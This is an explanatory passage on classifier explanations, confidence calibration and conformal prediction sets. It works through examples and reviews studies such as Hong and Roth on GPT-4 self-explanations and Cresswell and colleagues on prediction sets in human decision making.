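Adding explanations changed few predictions. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another described dentists only as unlike "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods scored 71.2%. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

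Hiding the class names caused a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing what the anonymous labels meant. The researchers created an empty explanation that only named the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. The paper recommends including such an empty explanation in every test for comparison, and testing on more of the classifier's errors.

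These language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. The researchers still tested few classes, even with models in place of people. They reduced two tasks with 28 classes to groups of three, partly because learning the classifier's behaviour on every class would have taken too many examples.

### Language models that explain themselves

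Some models can explain their own answers in words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

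Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people understand the model. The evidence is weak, because a gain of two points could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each phase. Confidence rose much more, which is more worrying because people who feel surer without being right more often may check the model less. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

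Language models that took the same test gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of this gain may come from declining to answer less often. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. On this evidence, language models are a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people.

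### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. Confidence is *calibrated* if it agrees with the actual frequency of correct answers. If ŷ is the predicted class, y the true class and c the confidence, this means

$$P(\hat y = y \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value p. Among answers with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the true figure might be only 80%.

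To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*,

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the N answers fall in bin b, acc(b) is their accuracy and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

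A common way to correct confidence, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 84%, and T = 2 lowers this to 63%. Scaling changes the confidence but not the top class, so the decision regions and the errors stay the same.

To be useful, confidence must be not only calibrated but also lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A classifier that is right on 80% of inputs could give every answer a confidence of 80%. It would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to check.

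Some methods of calibrating a classifier's confidence are difficult to use with many classes. One approach calibrates each class separately, treating it as a yes-or-no question such as whether an image shows a goblet. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that a set of 25,000 ImageNet images then has only 25 positive examples for each class. Adjusting 1,000 probabilities independently can also change which class has the highest probability, and this often lowers accuracy. Other methods have more parameters when there are more classes, and they overfit the calibration data.

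The paper's solution is to have a calibration method learn a single task for all classes, which is to predict from the confidence alone whether the classifier is correct. There are only two outcomes, correct or incorrect, however many classes there are, and Bansal and colleagues used the same two values to define the error region. In experiments with many image and text classifiers, this change considerably improved standard calibration methods.

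### What the top probability leaves out

Suppose a network gives 500 "goblet" answers and 500 "vase" answers, all with 80% confidence. If it is right on 60% of the goblet answers and 100% of the vase answers, it is right on 80% of all 1,000 and counts as calibrated. But for someone who works only with goblets, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Top-label calibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within each predicted class, but checking this again leaves few examples per class.

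Calibrating the top probability also does nothing to ensure that the other probabilities are accurate. *Class-wise calibration* requires this of every class: among all images with a 20% probability of "cat", 20% should be cats. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, show that this can still fail if someone combines classes. A user might want to know whether a picture shows an animal, when cats and dogs are the only animals on the list. The following example has four equally large groups of images:

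| Group | Cat: stated | Cat: actual | Dog: stated | Dog: actual | Either: stated | Either: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Groups 1 and 2 both have a stated cat probability of 20%, and on average 20% of their images are cats. Every other stated probability of a cat or a dog also matches the average frequency. But the stated probability of an animal is off by 20 percentage points in every group. This matters for ImageNet because so many of the errors there are between similar classes. A network might split most of its probability among several dog breeds, and a user would have to add up the probabilities of all the breeds to get the probability of a dog.

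The strictest standard, *canonical calibration*, would solve this problem. It requires that, among all inputs for which the classifier gives the same full list of probabilities, the true classes occur with exactly those frequencies. A classifier that meets this standard is also calibrated for any combination of classes.

Canonical calibration is hard to check because a classifier can output so many different lists of class probabilities. Suppose a classifier always divides its probability equally among half of the classes. With 20 classes, it can do this in 184,756 ways, and with 1,000 classes in about 10²⁹⁹ ways. Gopalan and colleagues use a large collection of clearly different lists to prove that the number of examples needed to check canonical calibration can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

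A perfectly calibrated classifier can be impossible to distinguish from a badly calibrated one until the same list of class probabilities appears twice. In the calibrated case, the true class of each input is drawn at random from the stated probabilities. In the badly calibrated case, each list always goes with one fixed class, which was originally drawn at random from that list. With V equally common lists, the first repeat takes roughly √V examples, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

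Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards that are still useful, such as *decision calibration*, which requires the probabilities to predict correctly how much a user will lose by acting on them. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) tested this on ImageNet, using 40,000 images to adjust the probabilities and 10,000 to test them. The adjustment still helped with 1,000 classes, though less than with few, and it degraded much less than Dirichlet calibration, an older method, as the number of classes grew.

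Gopalan and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no program can achieve decision calibration efficiently in every case, even though it needs only a moderate number of examples. The difficulty comes from sharp cutoffs, such as selecting all inputs where the probability of an animal is at least 70%. Finding the worst such cutoff is as hard as the halfspace learning problem that also makes auditing hard.

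Their alternative, *projected smooth calibration*, replaces the sharp cutoffs with functions that change gradually. It guarantees that, for every set of classes, the stated probability that the true class belongs to the set is close to a calibrated one. For K classes and a permitted error α, checking it takes a number of examples and steps of order

$$K^{O(1/\alpha)}.$$

For any fixed α, this is polynomial in K, so the standard is tractable in theory, but it can still require far too many examples in practice. With K = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the bound is 10³⁰ if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1. If users care only about small sets of classes, the bound on the number of examples depends on the size of those sets instead of K, which is more promising.

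### Prediction sets

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a *prediction set*, a list of classes built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, called its *coverage*. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works with any classifier and doesn't require its probabilities to be calibrated.

For each of n labelled examples that were not part of the training data, a program computes a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means the classifier did badly. To allow an error rate of δ, the program sorts the scores and takes the one at position

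$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the cutoff q, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are nine examples, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90, and the desired coverage is 80%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.65 and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 35%:

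| New photograph | Probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wolf 90%, husky 7%, fox 3% | Wolf |
| 2 | Wolf 48%, husky 40%, fox 12% | Wolf, husky |
| 3 | Wolf 34%, husky 33%, fox 33% | Empty |

The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true class. The empty set for the third photograph is unhelpful because users most need candidates when the classifier is unsure. Other scoring methods reduce this problem.

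Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets in a randomised trial whose analysis they had registered in advance. Participants classified photographs of objects, emotions in online comments or names in sentences. One group worked alone, another always saw the model's top three classes, and a third saw conformal prediction sets. The researchers aimed for the same coverage in both kinds of list:

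| Task | Classes | Model's top answer correct | True class in top three | True class in prediction set | Average size of prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given the top three classes. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the varying size of the sets, which indicates how uncertain the model is. The sets were also smaller on average, which could explain much of the benefit. Someone who picked objects at random would be right about 32% of the time with the top three classes and more than half the time with the conformal sets.

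The trial also had no group that saw only the model's top answer with a confidence figure, so it shows that conformal sets are better than fixed lists of three, but not that they are better than ordinary confidence figures. Participants could not see the probabilities or the order of the classes, so they could not tell whether two classes in a set had probabilities of 60% and 40% or almost equal ones. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more generally that the value of prediction sets for human decisions remains unclear, because a coverage guarantee has no simple connection to what people want to achieve or how they use the set.

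With hundreds of classes, a short set could help a lot by reducing the list to a few candidates. The trial did not test this, because the researchers had cut the object task to 20 classes to keep it manageable. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) used photographs of many plant and animal species, but its users were simulated. One was an expert who always recognised the right species if it was in the set, and another picked from the set at random. If a set of ten species has 95% coverage, the expert is right 95% of the time and the random guesser 9.5%.

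Average coverage can also hide poor coverage of particular classes. The simulated expert's accuracy on a species equals the coverage for that species, so even an expert will usually misidentify a rare plant if the prediction sets usually omit it. In the paper, a scoring rule that accounts for class frequency raised accuracy on the species with the lowest coverage, with only a slight loss on those with the highest.

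### When confidence fails

Both calibration and prediction sets rely on new inputs resembling the labelled examples used to set them up. Conformal prediction requires the old and new inputs to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Suppose 95% of the calibration photographs were daytime scenes and 5% night scenes, and the prediction sets contain the true class for 82% of daytime scenes and 42% of night scenes. Overall coverage is the promised 80%, but someone who uses the classifier only at night gets 42%.

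Choosing inputs by hand can also break the coverage guarantee. Cresswell and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Babbar and colleagues for showing participants images selected because the model's top answer was wrong. The images came from the same data, but selecting them this way meant the guarantee no longer applied.

On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier can be wrong with very high confidence. In the three-class example, the model's scores are x, y and 1 − x − y, and the model was built for inputs in the unit square. At (0.5, 0.1), softmax gives class A a probability of 39%. At (50, 10), far outside that square, the scores are 50, 10 and −59, and A's probability is almost 100%. Confidence depends only on the gaps between scores, and here the gaps keep growing with distance from the familiar inputs. Temperature scaling would not help, because for any fixed temperature T, a point farther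 out would again get almost 100% confidence.

Softmax also must divide 100% of the probability among the listed classes even when none of them is right, as with some ImageNet images. For such an image, every non-empty prediction set is wrong.

Wrong labels cause a different failure, because calibration compares confidence with the labels, not with the truth. EVA-02, for example, seems to have learned some of ImageNet's labelling errors. If developers calibrate such a network with the original labels, it can be highly confident in a wrong answer and still look well calibrated.
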